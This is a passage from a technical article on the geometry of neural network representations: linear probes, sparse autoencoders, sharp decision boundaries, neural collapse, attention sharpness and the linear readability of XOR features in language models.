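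A rotation has much less freedom to do this, at least when the test includes many inputs that weren't used to choose the rotation. Linearity is therefore partly a hypothesis about the network and partly a restriction that makes the test informative. If a linear map passes, that supports a linear representation. If it fails, a nonlinear representation remains possible, but a nonlinear map that passes can establish one only if the map is simple in a way the researcher specified beforehand.

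### Dictionaries of directions

Probes find only the concepts that someone thinks to look for, which is how "mine" and "yours" escaped the first study of OthelloGPT. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, usually one with many more directions than x has dimensions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the common design with two equations:

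z = g(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first equation, the encoder, takes the inner product of x with each column of W and adds a bias. The function g sets most of the results to zero. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes every negative number, a JumpReLU autoencoder also zeroes positive numbers below a threshold, and a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest. The remaining entries of z, called latents, give the amount of each feature. In the second equation, each latent multiplies its own direction in the dictionary D. The sum of these products, plus a constant c, is the reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, usually together with a penalty on the size or number of active latents.

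Many of the resulting latents are easy to interpret. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one latent responded to words beginning with "w". In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it steered the model's text towards the bridge, which is evidence that the model uses this feature as well as that it can be decoded. OthelloGPT allows a stricter check because probes had already located its features. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT".

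Some of the misses may come from the geometry the design assumes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when an inner product exceeds a threshold, so it can match a concept exactly only if a half-space contains all of the concept's examples and nothing else. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane, some far from the origin and some closer in. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent responds to every example of a concept and to nothing else. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one.

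TopK has a different weakness, which is that it uses the same number of latents, k, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues created five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained at least 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. Low scores for the ReLU design don't prove that a concept is nonlinear, because the design is trained for reconstruction, and a linear probe trained directly on the concept might still separate it.

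Even the standard dictionary designs depend on distances, because their training objective includes reconstruction error. Stretching the activation space with an affine map would leave every half-space a half-space, but it would change the relative sizes of the reconstruction errors, and therefore which dictionary training would produce.

### How a specific feature silences a general one

Sparsity causes a further problem when one concept implies another. Suppose a network represents "mammal" by a unit vector m, and adds an orthogonal unit vector g if the mammal is a dog. The activation for a dog is then m + g. A faithful dictionary would use two latents for it, with an amount of 1 each. But the dictionary could instead store the combined direction (m + g)/√2 and use it alone, with an amount of √2. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but if the sparsity penalty is the sum of the amounts,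 the penalty is 2 for the first and about 1.41 for the second, so training favours the second.

The "mammal" latent must then be inactive for dogs. This is possible if its encoder direction is m − g, which gives 1 for other mammals and 0 for dogs. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studied latents for the first letters of words. A latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on certain words, such as "short", that had their own latents. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the first letter of "short". In the dog example, m is still present in every dog's activation, and a linear probe could find it.

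Concepts that vary along a curve cause a related difficulty. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out that a dictionary can sensibly cover a curve either with a small group of latents that spans the whole subspace containing it, or with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. In practice, they found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents that don't divide the curve clearly between them. They suggest this is one reason that separate training runs produce different dictionaries, and that steering with a single latent often works badly, because it pushes the activation off the curve.

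### Why training produces directions

One explanation starts from the softmax, which makes the log-odds between two words equal to the inner product of the final activation with a fixed vector. If changing a concept shifts those log-odds by the same amount in every context, the corresponding changes in the activation must all have the same inner product with that vector, though they could still differ in other ways. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that the softmax and the usual training objective favour a linear structure. In their setting, gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error, eventually makes the changes parallel. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, the argument covers only the last layer.

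The training data also matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear map could turn a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, into its activation for the related object, such as that country's capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. It failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. It remains unclear whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure or only accompanies it.

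Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived the whole course of learning for a simple case. Their inputs are red or blue squares and circles. Write s = 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and k = 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation for each of the four combinations is then

constant + sS + kK + skX

where S, K and X are vectors. The product sk depends on whether s and k are equal, so X carries the XOR of shape and colour. The step from circle to square is 2(S + X) for red shapes and 2(S − X) for blue ones. If S and X are orthogonal, the cosine similarity of the two steps is

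α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |X|²/|S|²

Shape therefore has a single direction, with α = 1, only if there is no XOR component. Yang and colleagues prove that a linear network with one hidden layer ends training with

ν = √(ν_in × ν_out)

where ν_in and ν_out are the same ratio for the inputs and for the correct outputs. Suppose the inputs vary as much with the XOR as with shape, so ν_in = 1, and ν_out = 0.04. Then ν is 0.2 and α is about 0.67. Depth gives the outputs more weight, and with four hidden layers α rises to about 0.86. If the correct outputs contain no XOR component at all, α reaches 1. This is the case when the network simply has to name the shape and the colour separately. Next-word prediction is noisier, so there is no guarantee of perfectly parallel steps in a language model.

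When the outcome favours shape over the XOR, α can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. With smaller initial weights, α comes closer to 1 and stays there longer. A direction that looks stable at the end of a training run might therefore weaken if training continued.

These exact solutions assume a linear network, two concepts and a last layer that is always at its best setting. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity, including the ReLU, never raise a positive α and generally lower it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the feedforward layer just before the activations they measured. They used 18 concepts, such as the change from English to Spanish. The steps became more nearly parallel for all 18. Probes transferred to new cases at least as well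 as before for 17 of them, though average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

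## How does a smooth network produce a sharp boundary?

A direction gives each activation a score that changes gradually as the activation moves, whereas a yes-or-no answer has to switch somewhere along the way. One way to get from the first to the second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(kx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x is the score minus the threshold, so the hyperplane lies at x = 0, and k sets the steepness.

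| x | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| −0.01 | 0.498 | 0.475 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Width of the zone between 0.05 and 0.95 | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.059 |

As k grows, the curve approaches a step everywhere except at x = 0, where it stays at 0.5. The curve is still continuous for every finite k, so inputs close enough to the hyperplane get intermediate values. A boundary is sharp in practice when hardly any inputs fall that close to it.

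A network can raise k by enlarging its weights. In *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks*, van den Berg (2016) points out that multiplying the weights and the bias by the same factor narrows the zone without moving the hyperplane. Multiplying only the weights also narrows the zone, but it moves the hyperplane unless the bias is zero. The gradual zone is useful during training because gradient descent uses the gradient, which measures how small changes in the weights affect the error. Van den Berg shows that examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing to the gradient. With a true step, the slope would be zero on both sides of the boundary, so gradient descent could not adjust the weights.

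### The cells of the output layer

The last step of a language model can contain a real jump. If the program always picks the token with the highest logit, a tiny change in the final activation can switch the output from "odd" to "even", although the logits and probabilities themselves change continuously. If the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, only the odds change. Write h for the final activation, and w and b for a token's vector and bias. Between these two tokens, the share of the probability that goes to "odd" is

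σ((w_odd − w_even) · h + b_odd − b_even)

This is a sigmoid again, and its steepness is the length of the difference between the two token vectors.

Token i has the highest logit wherever the following holds for every other token j:

(w_i − w_j) · h + b_i − b_j > 0

Each of these inequalities describes a half-space, and the token's cell is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. Such a region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two activations both lead to "odd", every weighted average of them does too.

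It is tempting to assume that the winning token is the one whose vector lies nearest to the activation. Expanding the squared distance shows when this is true:

|h − w_i|² = |h|² − 2 w_i · h + |w_i|²

Since |h|² is the same for every token, the highest logit belongs to the token with the smallest value of

|h − w_i|² − (|w_i|² + 2b_i)

The part in brackets is a bonus that favours tokens with long vectors or large biases. The nearest token wins everywhere only if all tokens have the same bonus, which, in a model without output biases, means that all token vectors have the same length. The cells are then ordinary Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to its own centre than to any other. With unequal bonuses, the cells form a power diagram, also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, and the nearest token can lose. For example, suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has the vector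 (3, 0), and there are no biases. An activation of (1, 0) coincides with A's vector, but B wins because its score is 3 and A's is 1.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the equal-length condition but drops it when defining the regions that belong to tokens. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the general result and note that the lengths vary from token to token in practice. They place the centres at w/2 instead of w and adjust the bonus to b + |w|²/4. This produces the same cells, so the distance from an activation to a cell's centre depends partly on convention.

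Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells. A union of convex cells may not be convex, so separating the words for animals from those for plants may take more than one flat boundary.

### Flat pieces inside the network

Many networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of a sigmoid. A ReLU has a corner but no jump, and two of them are enough to build a steep ramp:

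ReLU(kx + ½) − ReLU(kx − ½)

The function is 0 up to x = −1/(2k), rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1/(2k), and stays at 1 after that. With k = 100, the rise is only 0.01 wide.

With more inputs, each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a hyperplane, with the unit on (above zero) on one side and off on the other. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs that share one pattern of on and off units across the whole network form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Within it, the network computes a single affine map. The number of regions grows quickly. Van den Berg gives the maximum for n hyperplanes in d dimensions as

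C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in a plane make at most 7 regions, while 20 hyperplanes in ten dimensions can make 616,666.

Deeper units can have boundaries that bend. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which three first-layer units divide a plane into 7 regions and a second-layer unit adds one more boundary. That boundary is straight within each region but turns whenever it crosses a first-layer line, because one of the unit's inputs switches on or off there. It forms a closed ring that cuts six of the regions in two, making 13 regions in total. The second-layer unit can therefore separate the inside of a closed area from the outside, which no single hyperplane in the input space can do. Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has, on average,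 at most 2d neighbours, where d is the input dimension, however many units the network has.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue that polytopes describe a network better than directions alone. Scaling up an activation keeps its direction but can move it into another polytope, where the later layers apply a different affine map. When they scaled up an image classifier's activation for a photograph of a cougar, the classification changed to cheetah. They also found that the density of polytope boundaries reflects boundaries between meanings.

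The polytope description is exact for ReLU networks, but there are far too many polytopes to interpret one by one. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring polytopes to have similar affine maps and meanings, so a boundary between polytopes is not generally a boundary between concepts. Most current language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so they have no exact polytopes. Ma and Wolfinger approximate each smooth function with a small ReLU network that is accurate enough for a given dataset. Attention needs separate treatment because its weights come from a softmax. Ma and Wolfinger describe it as moving an activation from one region to another.

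### Neural collapse

A classifier can also keep inputs away from its boundaries by gathering each class's activations in one place. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied networks that kept training after they stopped making errors on their training examples. The last-layer activations of each class converged on the class average, with almost no variation left, an effect called neural collapse. The class averages, measured from their common centre, also approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. If the output vectors have the same arrangement, they meet the equal-length condition, and the output cells become ordinary Voronoi cells.

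Collapse on training examples does not guarantee good performance on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a standard image classifier did not collapse on test images the way it did on training images. It also describes several settings where more collapse in training coincided with worse test results.

Language models have a harder task, since the same context can continue in many ways and some tokens are far more common than others. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that, across hundreds of language models, properties associated with collapse grew stronger with model size and training, and correlated with generalisation even at a fixed size. But models that follow this trend can still be far from collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took activations from just before the last layer of 14 language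 models, grouped them by the token that came next, and grouped the tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91% of the variance was among activations with the same next token, and only 4 to 12% was between categories.

Abrahao argues that most of this spread stores information about the context. Suppose a category contains only two tokens, and the context determines which of them fits. If all the activations for this category collapsed to one point, the model would assign the two tokens the same relative probability in every context. For two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread D, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, satisfies

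D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here q is the average probability of the first token relative to the pair, I is the information the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two token vectors. A larger R allows a steeper boundary, so the activations don't have to be as spread out. Abrahao measured the spread for 286 pairs of tokens, along the direction that determines which token is more likely, and the median was 21 times the minimum the inequality requires. The inequality therefore explains why the activations can't collapse completely, but not why they vary as much as they do.

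Some earlier evidence for collapse is weaker than it looked. With K classes at equal angles, the cosine similarity of any two class averages is −1/(K − 1), and researchers have treated an average cosine near this value as a sign of collapse. Abrahao shows that subtracting the common centre always gives this average when the resulting vectors have equal lengths, and withdraws earlier claims that relied on it. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average cosine of −1/3, the same as four vectors at equal angles, even though some pairs are at right angles and others are opposite.

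### Measuring how a layer stretches its inputs

Classes need not shrink to points for a network to move inputs away from a boundary. It can stretch the space near the boundary and compress the rest. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, measured this with the pullback metric, which gives the distance an activation moves when an input changes slightly. If an activation z depends on two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, the metric is a table with the entries

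G_ij = (∂z/∂θ_i) · (∂z/∂θ_j)

and a small change in the angles moves the activation by a squared distance of

G₁₁ dθ₁² + 2G₁₂ dθ₁ dθ₂ + G₂₂ dθ₂²

The entries G₁₁ and G₂₂ are large where the layer stretches the input space. G₁₂ is zero where changing the two angles moves the activation in perpendicular directions.

A single unit is enough to see the effect. Let θ be the position of a point on a circle of radius 1, and let the answer be yes for angles between 0 and 180 degrees. Since sin θ is positive in exactly that range, the unit can compute tanh(3 sin θ), where tanh is a sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. Its metric has one entry:

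| Angle | G | Movement of the output per unit of movement on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (boundary) | 9 | 3 |
| 45° | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 90° (middle of the class) | 0 | 0 |

The unit stretches the circle threefold at the boundary, and at 45 degrees it already compresses it to about an eighth.

The sine also folds the circle onto a line segment, because pairs of angles such as 45 and 135 degrees have the same sine and the unit maps them to the same point. A homeomorphism can't map two points to one, so this unit doesn't preserve the topology of its input. The fold loses nothing relevant to this task, since angles with the same sine always have the same answer.

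### Discretising first, then applying logic

Brandon and colleagues used two such angles. The network's input was

x = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

Each input was a pair of angles. These pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring, because each angle runs around its own circle. Each angle stood for a statement that was true on one half of its circle and false on the other. Small networks were trained to output the AND, OR or XOR of the two statements. The inputs varied continuously, but the correct output could only be 0 or 1.

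For AND, what a purely linear network would learn can be calculated in advance. The correct output correlates with the two sines but not with the cosines, so training increases the weights on the sines and leaves those on the cosines unchanged. A network with four tanh units, trained on XOR, also ended up with weights close to zero on both cosines, but this calculation doesn't explain why, because the correct output for XOR doesn't correlate with the sines either. The network had almost folded both circles, and folding them completely reduces the torus to a square patch of a plane.

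The networks stretched the space in the hidden layer near the boundaries of the two statements and compressed it elsewhere. At the output, they stretched the space only where the correct answer changes. The difference is clearest for AND. If the second statement is false, the AND of the two stays false even when the first changes from false to true. The hidden layer still separates the two sides of the first statement's boundary, but the output does not. Brandon and colleagues interpret this to mean that the hidden layer turns continuous inputs into nearly discrete ones and the next layer applies the logic.

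They tested whether this division is necessary by comparing XOR networks with one and two hidden layers. XOR requires at least one hidden layer even when the inputs are already discrete, so a network with only one has no separate layer for discretising. The network with two hidden layers discretised the angles in the first, as in the AND and OR tasks. The network with one hidden layer discretised the angles and computed XOR in the same layer. Its pattern of stretching was more complicated, but it performed similarly. The second hidden layer therefore makes the two-stage solution possible, but a network can give sharp answers without it.

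The size of the initial weights made a larger difference. Networks that start with small random weights tend to learn features suited to the task (the rich regime). With large initial weights, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point (the lazy regime). Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on XOR but left out a square patch of the torus. Both kinds learned the training region, but only the rich networks gave the right answers in the patch. Folding may explain this, since a network that treats 45 and 135 degrees alike needs only one of them in its training data. The lazy networks did not fold the inputs, because they projected them in random, nearly orthogonal directions.

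The sharpness of the boundary also depended on how reliable the inputs were. When Brandon and colleagues added random noise to the angles during training, the stretching near the boundaries decreased and the outputs there changed more gradually. These outputs closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives for inputs with that much noise, so a gradual boundary can be the correct response to noisy inputs.

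These were very small networks with artificial inputs, and Brandon and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden layers to test their interpretation. The pullback metric also depends on the ordinary inner product, so applying an invertible linear map to the hidden activations would change the amount of stretching. The folds are more robust, because two inputs with the same activation still have the same activation after any such map.

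### Where sharpness fails

Attention layers need sharp choices too, for example to pick out the one relevant token in a long prompt. A softmax turns the score s_i of each token into a weight:

weight_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

The temperature T works like 1/k in the sigmoid, so a lower temperature gives a sharper choice. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the choice cannot stay sharp as the number of tokens n grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, the numerator is at most e^(δ/T) times as large as any term in the sum below it, so

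weight_i ≤ e^(δ/T) / n

With δ and T fixed, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. In a transformer, δ is bounded because a finite vocabulary and continuous layers keep the activations within a bounded region, however long the prompt is. The theorem applies to any softmax head that attends to all tokens at a fixed temperature above zero. The output layer avoids this problem because its vocabulary has a fixed size.

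Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Google's Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.69 across its attention heads. At T = 1, a head with this spread could put up to 95% of its weight on one of 16 tokens, but at most 7% on one of 4,000. A head with the widest spread, 14.78, could still put more than 99% on one of 4,000, so we can't tell from the theorem alone at what length a given model will fail.

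They also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out raised the last two figures only slightly, to 57.7% and 14.0%.

Later work has mostly made the temperature depend on length. To keep one token's weight constant against n similar competitors, e^(δ/T) must grow in proportion to n, so δ/T must grow like log n. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes Scalable Softmax, a method that multiplies the scores by s log n, with s learned separately for each head. Other analyses had arrived at √(log n) or (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile these results by showing that the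 right scale depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in prompts of around a million tokens to the same spreading of attention. It studies both rescaling the scores and shortlisting documents so that fewer tokens enter the softmax.

Too much sharpness causes a different failure. *SSA* (2025) finds that an unusually large input can make a softmax put nearly all its weight on one token, whether or not that token is relevant. Lowering the temperature also doesn't correct errors in the scores. At zero temperature, attention puts all its weight on the item with the highest score, so a small error can still make it choose the wrong one. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), trained networks at zero temperature chose correctly in only 36.3% of sets with 4,096 items.

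## Which logical functions can be read from directions?

If an activation carries two features, such as whether a number is even and whether it is greater than 5, a single direction and threshold may be enough to read a combination of them, such as "even AND greater than 5". The network then needs no extra computation to make the combination available. This works for almost every combination of two features, but not for XOR.

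### Why XOR fails on a flat square

Let a be 1 if the first statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let b do the same for the second. If each feature simply moves the activation along its own direction, the four combinations form the corners of a square, and a linear probe with weights u and v and bias c gives each corner the score

f(a, b) = ua + vb + c

Suitable weights and biases give a positive score exactly where AND or OR is true:

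| a | b | AND: a + b − 1 | OR: a + b + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

XOR needs positive scores at the two corners where a and b differ and negative scores at the other two. Adding up the scores along each diagonal of the square shows that this is impossible:

f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) = 2c = f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1)

Two negative numbers can't have the same sum as two positive ones. An affine map doesn't help, because it turns the square into a parallelogram, whose diagonals still cross at their midpoints.

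One direction and a threshold can read every logical function of two statements except XOR and its negation. Two statements have four combinations of truth values, and a function assigns true or false to each, so there are 16 functions. Of the 14 that can be read, two are constant, four depend on only one statement, four are true for exactly one combination, like AND, and four are false for exactly one, like OR. The share of readable functions falls quickly as statements are added, to 104 of 256 for three statements, 1,882 of 65,536 for four, and about one in 45,000 for five.

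Even AND is readable only if the activations stay close to the corners. Suppose instead that both features vary continuously and count as true whenever they are positive. AND is then false at (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) but true at their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4). Any half-space that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly.

### A third coordinate

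XOR becomes readable if the network adds a third coordinate, the product ab, which is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ. A linear layer can't compute this product, but two ReLUs can:

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

The four combinations now lie at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two differ in exactly two coordinates, so every pair is √8 (about 2.83) apart and the four points form a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate any one corner from the other three, or any two from the other two, so all 16 functions are readable. The score for XOR is −ab.

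k binary features have 2ᵏ possible combinations of values. Hyperplanes in d dimensions can divide at most d + 1 points in every possible way, so reading every function of k features takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 dimensions. For three features, the seven coordinates can be a, b, c and their products ab, ac, bc and abc. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for every function of 12 features (4,095 dimensions) but not of 13 (8,191). XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions. A hundred features and all 4,950 of their pairwise products would fit into 5,050.

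These counts cover only what a linear probe can decode. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calls this linear accessibility and distinguishes it from the claim that the network stores a feature linearly.

### XORs without an obvious use

In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks set out to disprove the surprising claim that language models linearly represent XORs of features even when they have no evident reason to, but ended up confirming it. The test used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activation at the final full stop. Marks then trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the remaining 20%.

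The probes decoded the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, though it is hard to see what a model would gain from knowing that a statement either begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both. An XOR of "not" with the truth of the statement would have been less surprising, because "not" reverses whether a statement is true. The result was the same when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

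Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". Afterwards, no probe could detect whether a statement contained "not", but a probe could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not". We should expect this if the XOR has its own direction, because the subtraction removes the b coordinate and leaves ab in place.

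A probe can score 75% on XOR without an XOR direction, because OR is readable from the flat square and agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. On a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, the XOR probe scored no higher than 75%, although probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately. Reading XOR therefore depends on something the model learned in training.

Probes can't always read the XOR of two features. Another researcher tried to replicate Marks's result with a different model, crossing "Alice" or "Bob" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were over 90% accurate for each feature but reached at most 75% for the XOR. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy for the XOR exceeded 75% only in the last layer and only at one point in training. Both results were informal and preliminary, but they make it unlikely that language models represent the XOR of every pair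 of features. Marks also used only probes, so we don't know whether LLaMA-2-13B uses these XORs.

### Why a probe should fail when the other feature changes

Marks noticed that readable XORs should make ordinary probes unreliable. If a researcher trains a probe for a on examples where b is always 1, then a and ab are equal in every example, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the feature from the product.

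To see what happens, write the activation as

aA + bB + s·abX

where A, B and X are orthogonal vectors of length 1 and s is the strength of the XOR direction relative to the other two. With b = 1, changing a from −1 to 1 moves the activation by 2(A + sX), so the probe learns the direction A + sX. Its score on the training examples is

a(1 + s²)

With b = −1 the product ab changes sign, and the same probe gives

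a(1 − s²)

If the XOR is as strong as the features themselves, s is 1 and the second score is always zero. The probe would classify its training data perfectly but do no better than chance once b changed. Any feature that happened to be constant in the training data could cause this failure.

Real probes usually do better. In the same experiment, a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, but probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

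A weaker XOR direction explains how a probe can survive. The second score divided by the first is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which is the cosine similarity α that Yang and colleagues use to measure how nearly parallel a concept's steps are, with their ratio ν equal to s². They also derive how often a probe makes mistakes in the new condition, assuming that its scores follow a bell curve:

error ≈ Φ(−Lα / 2σ)

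Here L is the length of the step from one value of the feature to the other in the new condition, σ is the spread of the activations along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The formula closely matched the measured errors in a deep ReLU network trained on artificial data.

The figures below apply it to the example, with a spread of 0.25 in every direction. The last column shows results for a separate probe that reads the XOR along X.

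| XOR strength s | Score for a = 1, b as in training | Score for a = 1, b changed | Errors about a, b changed | Errors about the XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | under 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | under 0.01% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 13% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% | under 0.01% |

At an XOR strength of 0.5, a probe can read the XOR with 98% accuracy, and the probe for *a* still transfers almost perfectly. With less noise, an even weaker XOR would be enough. The two apparently conflicting findings are therefore compatible. The LLaMA data fit this explanation. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first direction and "Alice" on the third, but the XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

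The score on the training examples rises with s, so it doesn't reveal this. Detecting the problem requires testing the probe on examples where b has changed.

If s is greater than 1, the score changes sign and the probe gets most answers wrong. Something similar happens in the brain. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) describes a classifier trained on neural activity to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was on the left or the right. When applied to the position of prey, it was 73% accurate for prey the person had chosen, but only 32% accurate for prey the person had not chosen, which is significantly below chance. The activity still encoded the unchosen prey's position, but along an axis that pointed the other way.

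### Where the XOR could come from

One explanation is that XORs are useful. An early layer has no information about which combinations later layers will use, so computing many of them in advance might help. This would also explain why pairs of features are more likely to have readable XORs than larger groups, whose XORs are useful less often.

Usefulness may also determine which features have strong directions, because logic alone doesn't. If features a and b take the values ±1, their XOR can be written as the product ab, but b is equally the XOR of a and ab. In OthelloGPT, for example, the feature with a clear direction is "mine", which is an XOR of colour and turn, and the rules of Othello make it more useful than colour.

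The XOR could also be a by-product of the many nonlinear steps that produce activations in later layers, since some direction among thousands may happen to track ab. The shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B counts against the simplest version of this idea, because it has just as many nonlinear steps. But in a small simulation with ten random ReLU layers, XORs were readable if each feature occurred many times in the input and unreadable if it occurred only once.

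Marks leaned towards a different version, in which the by-product comes from features the model computes for a reason. "Is Michael Jordan", for example, is an AND of a first name and a surname. If many such features correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, a probe can add up their signals. But Marks found it odd that these weak signals would add up to nearly perfect accuracy for features as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not".

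Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, followed up Marks's result with a network small enough to analyse. It had 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which only three were on at a time, and a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Newgas trained it so that a linear readout could give the AND of any two inputs. Each neuron ended up weighting every input by one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no particular pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, whose outputs are roughly as follows if we ignore the other inputs:

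| First input | Second input | Both weights 0.1 (P) | 0.1 and −0.25 (Q) | −0.25 and 0.1 (R) | Both −0.25 (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No column is a weighted sum of the others, so a suitable combination of the four gives any function of the two inputs:

AND = 4P − 4Q − 4R + 4T

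XOR = (20/3)Q + (20/3)R − (40/3)T

first input = 4P + (8/3)Q − 4R − (8/3)T

XOR became readable, although the network wasn't trained to compute it, because the neurons respond to the inputs in sufficiently varied ways. Fixing the first layer at random weights produced a similar pattern of readouts, so even random connections can make XORs readable when the inputs are sparse and there are enough neurons.

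The three formulas may also explain why probes still transfer. The weights for XOR form a vector of length 16.3, while those for the first input have length 6.8. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours the first input over XOR. If a probe without a bias is trained only on examples in which the second input is 0, the smallest weights that fit them are 10/3 for P and Q and −10/3 for R and T. When the second input changes to 1, this probe outputs 0 if the first input is 0 and 0.83 if it is 1, so it still distinguishes the two cases. Newgas notes that a different kind of penalty can favour XOR instead in some settings.

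A third explanation is interference. The model may compute a slightly differently depending on b, for example because an attention head that carries both "Alice" and "not" has to divide its attention between them. The vector for a would then be A + sX when b is 1 and A − sX when b is −1, which can be written as A + sbX. Multiplying by a gives

a(A + sbX) = aA + s·abX

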